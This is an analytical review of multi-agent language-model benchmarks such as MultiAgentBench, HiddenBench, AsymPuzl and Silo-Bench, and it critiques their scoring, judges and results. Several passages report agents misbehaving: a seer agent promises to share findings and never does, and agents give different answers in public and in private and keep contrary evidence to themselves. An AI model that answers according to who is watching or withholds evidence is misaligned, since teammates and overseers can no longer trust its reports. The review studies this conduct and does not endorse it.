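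Zhu and colleagues tested each model as the villagers and always used GPT-4o for the werewolves. The task score is the average of two percentages. The first measures how many goals the villagers complete, such as keeping the seer alive or voting out a werewolf, in single days played from 100 saved games. The second is the share of full games they win. Llama-3.3-70B won 35 percent of its full games, compared with 25 percent for GPT-4o villagers and less than 10 percent for each of the other four models. Without a known win rate for perfect play, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from poor coordination and how much from a game that favours the werewolves.

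The transcripts are more informative than the win rates. In one game, a GPT-4o seer learned on the first night that a player called Lucy was a werewolf. It told nobody and decided not to run for sheriff, a post with extra voting power, because it feared becoming a target. When the werewolves attacked the seer, the witch didn't know whether the victim was important because the seer had stayed silent. The witch kept its antidote, and the villagers lost.

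Llama-3.3-70B villagers won another game after losing their guard on the first night. The witch announced its role and became sheriff, and the seer later made its findings public. The dying witch passed the sheriff's badge to the seer, which used it to help remove a werewolf. The badge eventually reached the last villager, whose vote counted for 1.5 against the last werewolf's 1.

Speaking may not always be the seer's best choice, because werewolves hear public speeches too and a seer that reveals itself may die that night. Zhu and colleagues blame the first defeat on mistrust, but two selected games can't show whether secrecy was a mistake on average. A seer can also talk a lot without sharing any information. A Llama-3.1-8B seer repeatedly promised to share its findings but never did, and the players expelled it on the first day.

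### A milestone score that falls as teams grow

While the agents work, a model reads a summary of each round, decides whether the team has reached a milestone, and names the agents that contributed. In the research scenario, a milestone is either a first complete proposal or a significant improvement on an earlier one. Zhu and colleagues turn these decisions into a key performance indicator, or KPI:

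KPI = (1/*NM*) Σ *n*ⱼ.

Here *N* is the number of agents, *M* is the number of milestones, and *n*ⱼ is the number of milestones credited to agent *j*. The KPI is therefore the average share of milestones that an agent contributed to.

Suppose a team reaches all four of its milestones, and the model credits each one to a single agent. The credits add up to 4, so the KPI is 4/(4*N*), or 1/*N*. A single agent would score 100 percent, a team of three 33 percent and a team of seven 14 percent, even though each reached every milestone. The definition also doesn't specify whether *M* includes milestones the team never reached. If it does not, a team that reached one milestone and stopped would also score 1/*N*.

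The model can credit several agents with one milestone, but its instructions for research tasks limit it to the top two or three. With three names per milestone, a team of seven that reached every milestone would score 3/7, or 43 percent. The KPI thus depends on how many agents share each milestone as well as on how much the team finishes, so a team that sensibly gives each milestone to one specialist scores lower than one that puts three agents on everything.

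This affects how to read the experiment on team size. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to teams of one, three, five and seven agents. The KPI fell as teams grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of collaborating in larger groups. But the KPI would fall somewhat even if agents collaborated equally well at every team size, and the task score rose slightly. The coordination score rose sharply between one agent and three, partly because an agent working alone has nobody to talk to and should score zero for communication.

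In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 16 research tasks with their own memory system and newer models.

| Model | Task score, one agent | Task score, seven agents | Increase in text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.08 | 78.22 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 73.33 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.31 | 71.67 | 5.0 times |
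| Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.95 | 75.71 | 6.2 times |

For three of the four models, seven agents did about as well as one at five to seven times the cost. A task that one agent can do as well as a team is a poor test of teamwork, which is why later studies compare each team with a solo baseline. The single agents' coordination scores were all between 40 and 50. This is consistent with high marks for planning and zero for communication, which would average to no more than 50.

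### Whether the coordination score predicts success

The main experiment compared five models in the graph arrangement. Each cell below gives the task score, then the coordination score. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two, calculated from those figures. It is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Scenario | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Rank correlation |
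|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 80.87 / 52.40 | 80.80 / 49.50 | 80.00 / 72.00 | 70.20 / 55.90 | 84.13 / 52.00 | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | 6.12 / 54.40 | 0.21 / 75.00 | 9.15 / 69.00 | 5.05 / 63.60 | 33.60 / 61.50 | −0.5 |
| Database | 34.00 / 40.00 | 53.00 / 37.70 | 28.50 / 40.00 | 45.00 / 60.89 | 45.00 / 43.22 | −0.1 |
| Coding | 59.90 / 67.24 | 62.10 / 67.18 | 56.60 / 74.40 | 55.50 / 76.20 | 65.10 / 66.30 | −1.0 |
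| Bargaining | 72.81 / 73.36 | 72.13 / 71.46 | 73.15 / 69.56 | 71.67 / 72.00 | 74.47 / 74.20 | 0.3 |
| Werewolf | 12.64 / 60.00 | 19.82 / 60.60 | 36.33 / 76.30 | 15.69 / 75.90 | 14.06 / 60.10 | 0.9 |

These models are now several generations old, so the table is more useful for examining the scores than for choosing a model. In the March 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because, they say, one model leads on both in three scenarios. Their figures show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. In coding, the two scores rank the five models in exactly opposite orders. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the table does not support using judged coordination as a general predictor of success.

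The mismatch between coordination and task scores is largest in Minecraft, where Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score, 75.00, but placed almost no blocks correctly. It failed because fewer than half of the function calls it wrote would run, compared with about 80 percent for the other Llama models and almost all for the GPT models. Its agents might have planned well but been unable to carry out their plans. An experimenter who looked only at the task score would have mistaken the problem with function calls for poor teamwork.

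The judge's instructions help explain why the two scores diverge. The judge must assess whether messages are clear and fit each agent's profile and relationships, which a team can achieve while building nothing. The judge also sees the task results and must assess whether communication helped the team make progress. Where the two scores agree, as in Werewolf, the judge may have rated the communication highly partly because the team was winning. This possibility makes the correlation of 0.9 weaker evidence than it seems.

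To check the judge, Zhu and colleagues asked six people familiar with language research to rate 60 Werewolf tasks, with two people rating each one.

| Model | Communication, people | Communication, judge | Planning, people | Planning, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
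| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

MultiAgentBench reports that the model judge's communication ratings differ from people's by at most 0.38, but the gap for GPT-4o mini is 0.61, which is large when people's average ratings span only 1.32 points. People rated GPT-4o mini well above Llama-3.1-70B, while the judge rated it slightly below. The judge did agree with people that Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo communicated best. But averages can match even when a judge and a person disagree about individual games, and nobody made the same check for research, Minecraft or bargaining, where good communication may look quite different.

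### Arrangements, planning methods and time

Zhu and colleagues also compared the four arrangements on research tasks. The graph performed best, although the star's task score was similar. The tree used the most text and had the lowest task and coordination scores. These results are plausible for brainstorming, where no agent has to wait for another's work, but a chain or tree might do better on a task whose steps must happen in order.

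Zhu and colleagues tested four planning methods in the star arrangement. In the first, they simply prompted the planner for a plan, and in the second, they prompted it to reason step by step. In "group discussion", several agents contributed to the plan. In "cognitive self-evolving planning", the planner recorded the outcome it expected, compared it with the actual outcome, and used the difference in the next round. This last method had the best coordination score and almost the best task score, and it raised milestone achievement by 3 percent. Group discussion came last on every measure. The abstract of the version published in July 2025 keeps the 3 percent result but no longer names a best model or arrangement.

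Another experiment varied the limit on the number of rounds in ten Minecraft tasks. Both scores rose as the limit increased from one round to seven and fell sharply at ten, but the task score recovered at 20. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long conversations create overhead and conflicting instructions. But a team with 20 rounds also has to get through its first ten, so with only ten tasks, chance explains the dip at least as well.

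One Minecraft transcript shows how a team can use up its rounds without making progress. An agent asked a partner for help designing extra blocks, and the partner agreed. The first agent then replied with the partner's own sentence, and they sent almost the same words back and forth. They exchanged no more messages after the fifth round. The agents wrote clearly and politely but never said who would do what.

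### Newer models and different judges

Wu and colleagues also ran the coding, research and database scenarios with 100 tasks each. Without any memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.43 on coding and 75.12 on research. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, scored 65.10 and 84.13 in the original study. The most likely explanation for Claude's lower scores is that the judges applied different standards, since the newer study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Scores from different years and judges do not show whether agents have improved.

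Comparisons within the newer study are safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best task score on coding but the lowest coordination score, and GPT-4o mini had shown the same mismatch a year earlier. On the database task, all four models scored between 69 and 71, well above the 40 percent expected from guessing. Such close scores from different models suggest that something in the task, perhaps the overlapping faults, limits how well any team can do. MARBLE's own memory system slightly lowered all four models' task scores on coding.

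The software framework used to build the agents also affects scores. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) built the same agent design in three popular frameworks. They tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Research completion was between 92 and 100 percent for every combination of model and framework, which leaves little room to tell systems apart. Bargaining scores ranged from 75.6 to 93.6. Gemini 3 Flash alone varied from 75.6 to 89.0 depending on the framework, and the frameworks differ in their built-in prompts, how they offer functions to the model and how they handle errors. According to MASEval's documentation, its developers have not yet checked the results against the original implementation.

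In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they replaced the suite's own prompts, coordination code and function format with a set shared across seven benchmarks. Llama-3.1-70B's bargaining score fell by 33.7 points, about twelve times the 2.8-point gap between the best and worst models in the original bargaining results. A small lead on this scenario is therefore weak evidence that one model bargains better than another.

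Broad suites can still be useful for testing a change to a system when the models, software and judge stay the same. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, asked agents to rate their partners on eight traits, such as honesty and reliability, give evidence for each rating, and use these profiles when planning. On MultiAgentBench, these agents performed 3 to 29 percent better and coordinated 6 to 42 percent better than agents that only reasoned step by step, depending on the model and scenario.

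Abdurahman and colleagues first tried the method in simple games where they knew the right answer. One was the stag hunt, in which two players earn the most if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The partner was a script with fixed chances of choosing to cooperate and of carrying out its choice. Over 50 rounds, the profiles cut the shortfall against the best possible payoff from 65 to 15 percent. This is stronger evidence that the agents understood their partners than a higher rating from a judge would be, because the experimenters had set the partner's traits.

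### Tracing decisions in a hidden-role game

Win rates in Werewolf don't show why a team won, since a teammate's blunder can follow a good vote. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, built a nine-player version that makes individual decisions easier to examine. Only the game engine stores the true roles. Before each decision, it gives the agent a text listing the public events, that agent's private observations and its legal actions. The software enforces these limits, so the experiment doesn't depend on agents following an instruction to ignore what they shouldn't know.

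A separate program estimates the probability that each player has each role and updates these estimates after speeches, votes and other events. The experimenters can show the estimates to the agents or keep them for later analysis. They then compare the action that the estimates favour with the one the agent took. A difference may be a mistake, but the agent may also have noticed something in the conversation that the program missed, or it may be a werewolf trying to mislead the others.

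In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the werewolves' opponents won 20.5 percent of the time without the estimates and 39 percent with them. Witches also poisoned the wrong players less often. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. From the win rates alone, an experimenter might conclude that agents play better when they have a good record of who is probably lying.

The logs make that explanation doubtful, because agents' actions matched the estimates only about 21 percent of the time. The werewolves' opponents also benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the opponents did, which is hard to explain if agents simply benefit from better information. The comparison itself may be part of the reason. For the games without estimates, Gao and colleagues removed the estimates from a prompt designed around them, and agents may play worse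 with such a prompt than with one written for ordinary play. Gao and colleagues conclude that the cause is unresolved.

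## Experiments on whether agents volunteer what only they know

In the broad suites, an agent that misses a teammate's report can usually look up the same fact. But in a hidden profile, a private fact reaches the group only if the agent that holds it passes it on. Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study groups of people. The shared facts mislead every member in the same way, so a vote or an average of first opinions gives the wrong answer.

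People do badly at these tasks. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, covering 25 years of such experiments, found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact (summarised in *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of human groups helped by a language model, attributes incomplete sharing partly to limits on time and effort.

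Private facts are also less likely to come up because only one member can mention them. If each of four members independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a private fact comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact all four share comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The same odds apply to language agents if they don't know which of their facts are private.

### The evacuation task

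Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for language agents and called the resulting benchmark HiddenBench. In one task, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village after heavy rain. All four know the following:

- a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill;
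- West City has hotels ready with supplies;
- East Town offers shelter and volunteers;
- North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy;
- a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

Each leader also has one private fact.

| Agent | Private fact | What it means when combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | With agent 2's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
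| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | With agent 1's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | With agent 4's fact: fire blocks the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | With agent 3's fact: fire blocks the tunnel |

North Hill looks worst based on the shared facts, but its driveway is the only safe way out. No single private fact is enough to show this. Agent 4 knows about a fire but not where the truck is, and agent 3 knows where the truck was going but not that anything happened to it.

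The agents receive their facts in random order, and nobody tells them that the others have different ones. The standard prompt asks them to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent could state its private fact within that limit, but it doesn't know which of its facts is private and can't easily list them all.

### How HiddenBench was built

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks themselves and adapted five from earlier experiments with people. They then had GPT-4.1 write 200 more candidates and tested each on GPT-4.1 agents that answered without discussion, in ten sessions where the agents had all the facts and ten where each had only its own share. They kept a task only if agents were right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own share. Of the 200 candidates, 57 passed, which brought the total to 65.

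The filters rule out tasks that are too hard for one agent or too easy for agents that don't talk. But GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered most of the benchmark, so its solo baseline on those tasks is high by construction. Another model might interpret the clues differently. This is probably not a large problem for the strongest models. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the intended answer 98.1 percent of the time when it had all the facts, which suggests that the answers follow from the clues.

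### Results for models and people

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta in self-play and measured the share of agents that chose the right option, averaged over all tasks. Single agents with all the facts scored 80.7 percent, while teams scored 30.1 percent after discussion. The collaboration gap of 50.6 points is more than twice the 22.9 points that Park and colleagues found on problems built from documents.

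Team scores varied widely between models. Teams of Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67.1 percent, Gemini-2.5-Flash 55.0 percent and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 39.4 percent. Discussion did not help GPT-5-Nano, whose score fell by 0.4 points. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, 75 points, although it did well when it had all the facts. How well a model solved the problem alone was therefore a poor guide to how well it performed in a team.

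For comparison, Li and colleagues recruited 96 people in 24 groups of four and gave them the three tasks the researchers had written. Groups chatted for 15 minutes. Each member earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was right.

Raw scores are hard to compare, because people and GPT-4.1 also differed in how well they did with all the facts. A better measure is the share of the possible improvement that discussion achieved:

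(score after discussion − score before) / (score with all the facts − score before).

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts, no discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 teams | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 solved the tasks better than people when given all the facts, but gained less from discussion. The set-up may explain some of this difference, since people were paid and could write as much as they liked in 15 minutes. The best model may do about as well as people. By the same calculation, Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 59 percent of its gap, but on all 65 tasks rather than these three.

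### Failing to share or failing to reason

A team can fail because its agents never share their private facts or because they don't draw the right conclusion from them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed one part of the experiment at a time, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks.

| Change to the discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| None (15 rounds) | 23.3% |
| 5 rounds | 10.8% |
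| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Prompt to be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Telling agents that their facts differ | 36.7% |
| Telling agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One dissenting agent | 49.2% |
| Two dissenting agents | 34.2% |
| Three dissenting agents | 24.2% |
| Four dissenting agents | 37.5% |
| A secretary that summarises each round | 10.0% |
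| Forced disclosure of all facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The most informative result came from forced disclosure. Once every fact was in the conversation, the agents nearly always chose correctly, so they could reason about the clues. They did better than a single GPT-4.1 agent with all the facts, which scored 73.3 percent on these tasks. The solo baseline is therefore not an upper limit, and discussion can help once agents have the same information. The main problem in ordinary discussion was what Chu and Shen call selection, meaning that agents sent the wrong facts.

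The results with the secretary support this interpretation. The secretary summarised only what agents had already said, so it could remind them of those facts but couldn't add facts no one had mentioned. If forgetting had been the main problem, the summaries should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell, perhaps because the summaries repeated the shared facts that favoured the wrong option.

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model facilitator got human groups to share more information but did not improve their final choices. The paper's own tests suggest that a language model can give a fact more weight when labels show that it is widely held.

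The result for dissent is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that a little dissent prevents early agreement while too much stops a group from settling, but four dissenters did better than two or three. Teams of four dissenters were right 34 percent of the time before they exchanged a message, about as often as picking one of three options at random. In a hidden profile the popular option is always wrong, so an agent that opposes it has an advantage. One dissenter did help through discussion, which raised accuracy from 10 percent to 49.2 percent. But the same dissenter might do harm in ordinary work, where the group's first impression is often right.

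Li and colleagues also suggest that the decline at 20 rounds happened because long discussions reinforced a wrong consensus. With only three tasks, the difference between 15 and 20 rounds is small enough to be due to chance.

Their evidence on group size has a similar weakness. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in fives, 19.7 in sixes and 0.6 in sevens. But groups of different sizes did different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and larger groups had more clues to combine. *Silo-Bench* provides separate evidence that large groups struggle on algorithmic problems.

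In a large group, accuracy can also depend on whose messages each agent reads. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 24 agents a different clue and put a confidently wrong agent in an influential position. When agents read messages from only the most influential peers, the group followed the wrong agent. Accuracy rose by 64 points when they read messages from a wider range of peers. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so newer models may be harder to mislead.

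### Whether agents knew that their facts differed

One objection to HiddenBench is that agents had little reason to share information, because repeating a briefing is pointless if an agent assumes that everyone has received the same one. People in real teams usually know that their colleagues have seen different things.

Li and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed. Accuracy rose only from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, so not knowing about the difference was at most part of the problem for this model. Telling agents to share everything raised accuracy to 46.7 percent, still far below the result for forced disclosure.

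The test used one model on three tasks, which is too narrow to dismiss the objection. The limit on message length may also have affected the results. The published prompt template keeps the request for one or two sentences and adds extra instructions after it, so an agent told to share all its facts is also told to be brief and can't fully do both.

*AsymPuzl* shows what agents can do when it is obvious what information they lack. Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) gave two agents complementary views of a puzzle in which each position has a coloured shape. Alice knows only each shape's position, and Bob knows only its colour. On each turn, an agent can send a message and revise its own solution. With five pieces, Alice has 120 possible ways to assign the colours, but one complete message from Bob gives her all the information she needs to choose the right one.

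GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles at every size tested, from 3 to 20 pieces. They usually needed only two turns because each agent sent everything it knew. Other models tended to send one item at a time. Without feedback on their progress, GPT-4o solved 43.3 percent of the five-piece puzzles and Claude 3.5 solved 66.7 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2-11B agents solved none and tended to ignore their partners' messages. Most of the models could solve the puzzles when a single agent had all the information.

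Feedback sometimes helped. Telling GPT-4o agents which of their own positions were wrong raised their success rate to 63.3 percent. Claude 3.5 agents succeeded 83.3 percent of the time when each was told whether both halves were finished, but only 36.7 percent when each was also told which positions were wrong in both. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the extra detail confused the agents because they couldn't see the partner's solution that the corrections referred to.

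GPT-5 scored perfectly on AsymPuzl but had a large gap on HiddenBench, which suggests that strong models share well when they know what their partner lacks. Other differences may also contribute. HiddenBench used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and AsymPuzl has no misleading shared facts that could make agents stop talking early. AsymPuzl also repeats each agent's original clues every turn, which makes them hard to forget.

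### Asking compared with telling

An agent that volunteers useful information must guess what its partner doesn't know, whereas an agent that asks a question needs to know only what it is missing itself. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares volunteering with asking in a game based on Einstein puzzles, a type of logic puzzle.

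Two players sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin at each corner. Each can reach two of the bins and the middle of the table. They must put every object in its correct bin, using clues such as "these two objects go in the same row". One clue gives the bin for one object, and the others relate pairs of objects. The clues together have only one solution, but each player gets only some of them. Moving an object, sharing a clue and asking for one each take a turn, so a needless message wastes a turn.

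Peng and colleagues trained small models on games played by a planning program. They trained separate agents to share clues, to ask for them, to do both or to do neither. The "ask only" agents could answer questions but not volunteer anything. Each type then played 300 new games with a copy of itself. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1-8B when it wrote out its reasoning.

| Communication allowed | Games solved | Games solved with verifier |
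|---|---|---|
| Share and ask | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Ask only | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Share only | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| None | 38.3% | 54.3% |

Agents that could both ask and share did much better than those that could only share. When agents could only share, 79 percent of the clues they sent were redundant, compared with 60 percent when they could also ask. An agent may therefore send many messages without telling its partner anything useful.

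The verifier is a program that checks four candidate actions and picks the first acceptable one. It rejects impossible moves, repeated messages and placements that conflict with what the agent could deduce. For example, if objects A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, it infers that A and C do too. The verifier improved success by roughly 10 to 40 points across all models and conditions. Part of that improvement comes from the verifier's own logic, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the models became better at reasoning or sharing.

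Pairs whose players had different abilities did worse than pairs in which both players could share and ask. With the verifier, pairs of one player that could only share and one that could only ask solved 41 percent of games. The sharer could not request clues and the asker could not offer any without a request, so information flowed in only one direction.

When Llama 3.1-8B agents did not write out their reasoning, pairs that exchanged no messages still solved 84.7 percent of games, or 94.3 percent with the verifier. Peng and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts and common patterns of moves learned in training. With only four bins, guessing can work. The final score in this game is therefore poor evidence that agents shared information.

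Thirty people also played with the agents. They solved 92.2 percent of games with an agent that could share and ask, and 91.1 percent with a silent one, in about the same number of steps. But the silent agent made 3.64 rejected placements per game, compared with 1.92 for the other, and people found its behaviour more confusing. They kept trying to communicate with it even though it never replied.

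### Newer models on hidden profiles

Babu and colleagues reran HiddenBench on 12 models in 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, answered 95.4 percent of tasks correctly when given all the facts, but only 43.1 percent after the agents took turns to speak. The average score across the 12 models after discussion in fixed turns was 26 percent. These scores are based on the group's vote rather than each agent's answer, so they are not directly comparable with the original ones, but newer models clearly still had the problem.

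Their proposed solution, Consilience, is a program that directs the conversation. Before each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program then chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, share a new relevant fact, or briefly summarize the most useful evidence. It sends the first two requests to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's, and the other two to the agent that has spoken least.

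The best version raised average accuracy to 83 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 100 percent. Accuracy fell most when the least-heard agent was no longer asked for evidence. This fits the earlier finding that agents can use private facts once somebody gets them to share what they know. It also supports Peng and colleagues' evidence that asking helps, since an agent learns from the requests that new facts would be useful.

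The size of the improvement is less certain. The program tries every type of request and examines the likely reply before adding a request to the conversation, so it uses more computation and can discard unhelpful messages. The controlled scores are also all multiples of 1/45, while the scores for ordinary discussion are consistent with testing on all 65 tasks. Babu and colleagues may therefore have compared the methods on different sets of tasks, perhaps because they used the other 20 for calibration.

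In the hidden-profile task in *CollabSim*, three agents vote on job candidates, talk, and vote again. Chen and colleagues found that with an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 agents all chose the right candidate, Qwen3.6 agents did so 66.7 percent of the time, and Llama 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents never did. Every score in the experiment is 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100 percent, as one would expect from a single group of three, so the results can't reliably rank the models.

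The Claude group is another example of agents sharing what they knew without choosing correctly. In that group, 28 percent of messages linked the right candidate to a private clue, compared with 9 percent in the Qwen group, but only the Qwen group had any correct votes. Prompts based on theories of teamwork didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues report that agents sometimes treated this advice as a reason to be polite and agreed too early.

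### Keeping quiet about a disagreement

Agents can also withhold an opinion. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a team in which a few agents have the right answer and the majority is wrong. An agent in the minority hides its disagreement with probability *c*, and if it hides it, it then adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. If the agent speaks up, others may reconsider, and γ measures how strongly this moves the team towards the right answer on balance.

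Each round multiplies the number of correct agents by about

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The second term is the loss from agents that conform, and the third is the gain from those that speak up. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger, which requires *c* to be below γ/(γ + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the team can recover as long as agents hide fewer than about 55 percent of their disagreements.

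Mansuri and colleagues estimated these quantities for nine models by comparing each agent's public answer with its answer to a private question. On their own hidden-profile task and on HiddenBench, teams further above the threshold gained less from discussion. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. The private answers show that a model's answer depends on who will see it, though they may not reveal what the model "really believes".

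Models that reason before answering hid their disagreements less often but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share evidence for their own choice and keep contrary evidence private. As a result, their teams had enough evidence to find the answer less often, but used it well when they had it. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, and it gained more from discussion despite being the weaker model. Switching reasoning off also increased the gain from discussion. Agents in this experiment could share at most one private clue per message and could not argue freely, so the pattern may be weaker in open conversation.

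In a follow-up experiment, Mansuri and colleagues controlled the agents' public answers. Forcing agents to repeat the majority's view removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to state their own view helped GPT-4o-mini but not the other three models, which already gave the same answers in public and in private. Making those models more open about their conclusions could not help much, because the discussion could still lack the evidence that might have changed their answers.

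## Larger groups computing with scattered data

Computing problems, unlike hidden profiles, do not require agents to judge which facts matter. If 100 agents each hold a few numbers and must together find the largest, every agent knows that the others' numbers matter too, and a program can check the answer exactly. Experimenters can also enlarge the group without writing new tasks.

### Finding a maximum and sorting a list

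Suppose three agents hold the numbers {4, 9}, {7, 2} and {5, 8}, and every agent has to report the answer. To find the maximum, agents 2 and 3 send agent 1 their largest numbers, 7 and 8. Agent 1 compares these with its own 9 and sends 9 back to both, so the agents receive four numbers in total. To sort all six numbers, each agent must produce 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9. Each starts without four of these, so the agents have to receive 3 × 4 = 12 numbers in total.

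With *N* agents holding *k* numbers each, finding the maximum takes 2(*N* − 1) deliveries and sorting takes *N*(*N* − 1)*k*. For 100 agents with two numbers each, that is 198 deliveries for the maximum and 19,800 for sorting. An agent looking for the maximum can discard all but its largest number before it sends anything, but sorting requires every number.

In other problems, agents mainly need information from their neighbours. The running totals of 4, 9, 7, 2, 5, 8 are 4, 13, 20, 22, 27, 35. If each agent reports only the totals for its own part of the list, agent 2 needs only the 13 from agent 1, and agent 3 needs the 22 from agent 2. A chain of *N* − 1 messages is enough, although each agent has to wait for the one before it. Each agent could instead send its own subtotal to all the others at once, which takes many more messages but only one round.

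The order of messages also matters. Chu and Shen use a lookup problem in which one agent holds a table of *K* yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry it needs. If the table holder has to speak first, it must send on the order of *K* bits to be reliable. If the other agent asks first, the question takes about log₂*K* bits and the answer takes one, for a total of 11 bits with a table of 1,024 entries. In tests with smaller tables and a tight limit on message length, Qwen3.5 agents answered all 100 cases correctly when the question came first, but only 74 when the holder sent entries without knowing the question. Encoding the table more compactly removed this advantage.

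### Thirty tasks at three levels

*Silo-Bench* has 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels. Level I tasks, such as finding a maximum or counting votes, let each agent summarise its own data for a collector. Level II tasks, such as running totals, depend mostly on data from neighbouring agents. Level III tasks, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices, may need data from every agent. The number of messages needed grows in proportion to *N* at the first two levels, and at a rate between *N* log *N* and *N*² at the third.

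The experimenters ran every task once in each of 54 configurations, for a total of 1,620 runs. The configurations combined six group sizes (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents), three open-weight models and three communication channels (private messages, broadcasts to everyone, and files that all agents can read and write). In each round, all agents act at the same time, and their messages arrive in the next round. A run lasts up to 100 rounds. An agent that submits an answer takes no further part.

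Besides success, the experimenters measure partial correctness, the text generated per round and communication density, which is the number of messages divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents. The published success rates seem to be the average share of agents with the right answer, rather than the share of runs in which every agent was right. Some rates for a single task and channel are 52 or 99 percent, which would be impossible if each of the six runs counted only as a success or a failure.

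DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9 percent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 percent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 percent. The table gives DeepSeek's results.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

Success rates sometimes differed more within a level than between levels. At Level I, DeepSeek agents always found the majority vote but got a checksum right only 6 percent of the time, although both tasks need the same pattern of messages. A missing fragment or small error usually doesn't change the majority, but one missing number can change the checksum. Agents never succeeded at seven of the 30 tasks with any channel or group size, including pairs. Those tasks may be too hard for the model or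 scored too strictly, and they provide no evidence about the effect of adding agents.

DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, while the other two models did best with private messages. As DeepSeek groups grew from 2 to 100 agents, density fell from 2.80 to 0.14, but the average number of messages per agent (density multiplied by *N* − 1) rose from about 3 to about 14.

### Larger groups had larger problems

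Each agent received about the same amount of data at every group size, so the problem for 100 agents was 50 times as large as the problem for two. The experimenters therefore measured a solo baseline for each size. Each cell below gives GPT-OSS-120B's solo baseline, then its team score.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 / 82.0 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 80.0 / 41.0 |
| 5 | 93.3 / 65.0 | 70.0 / 47.0 | 73.3 / 22.0 |
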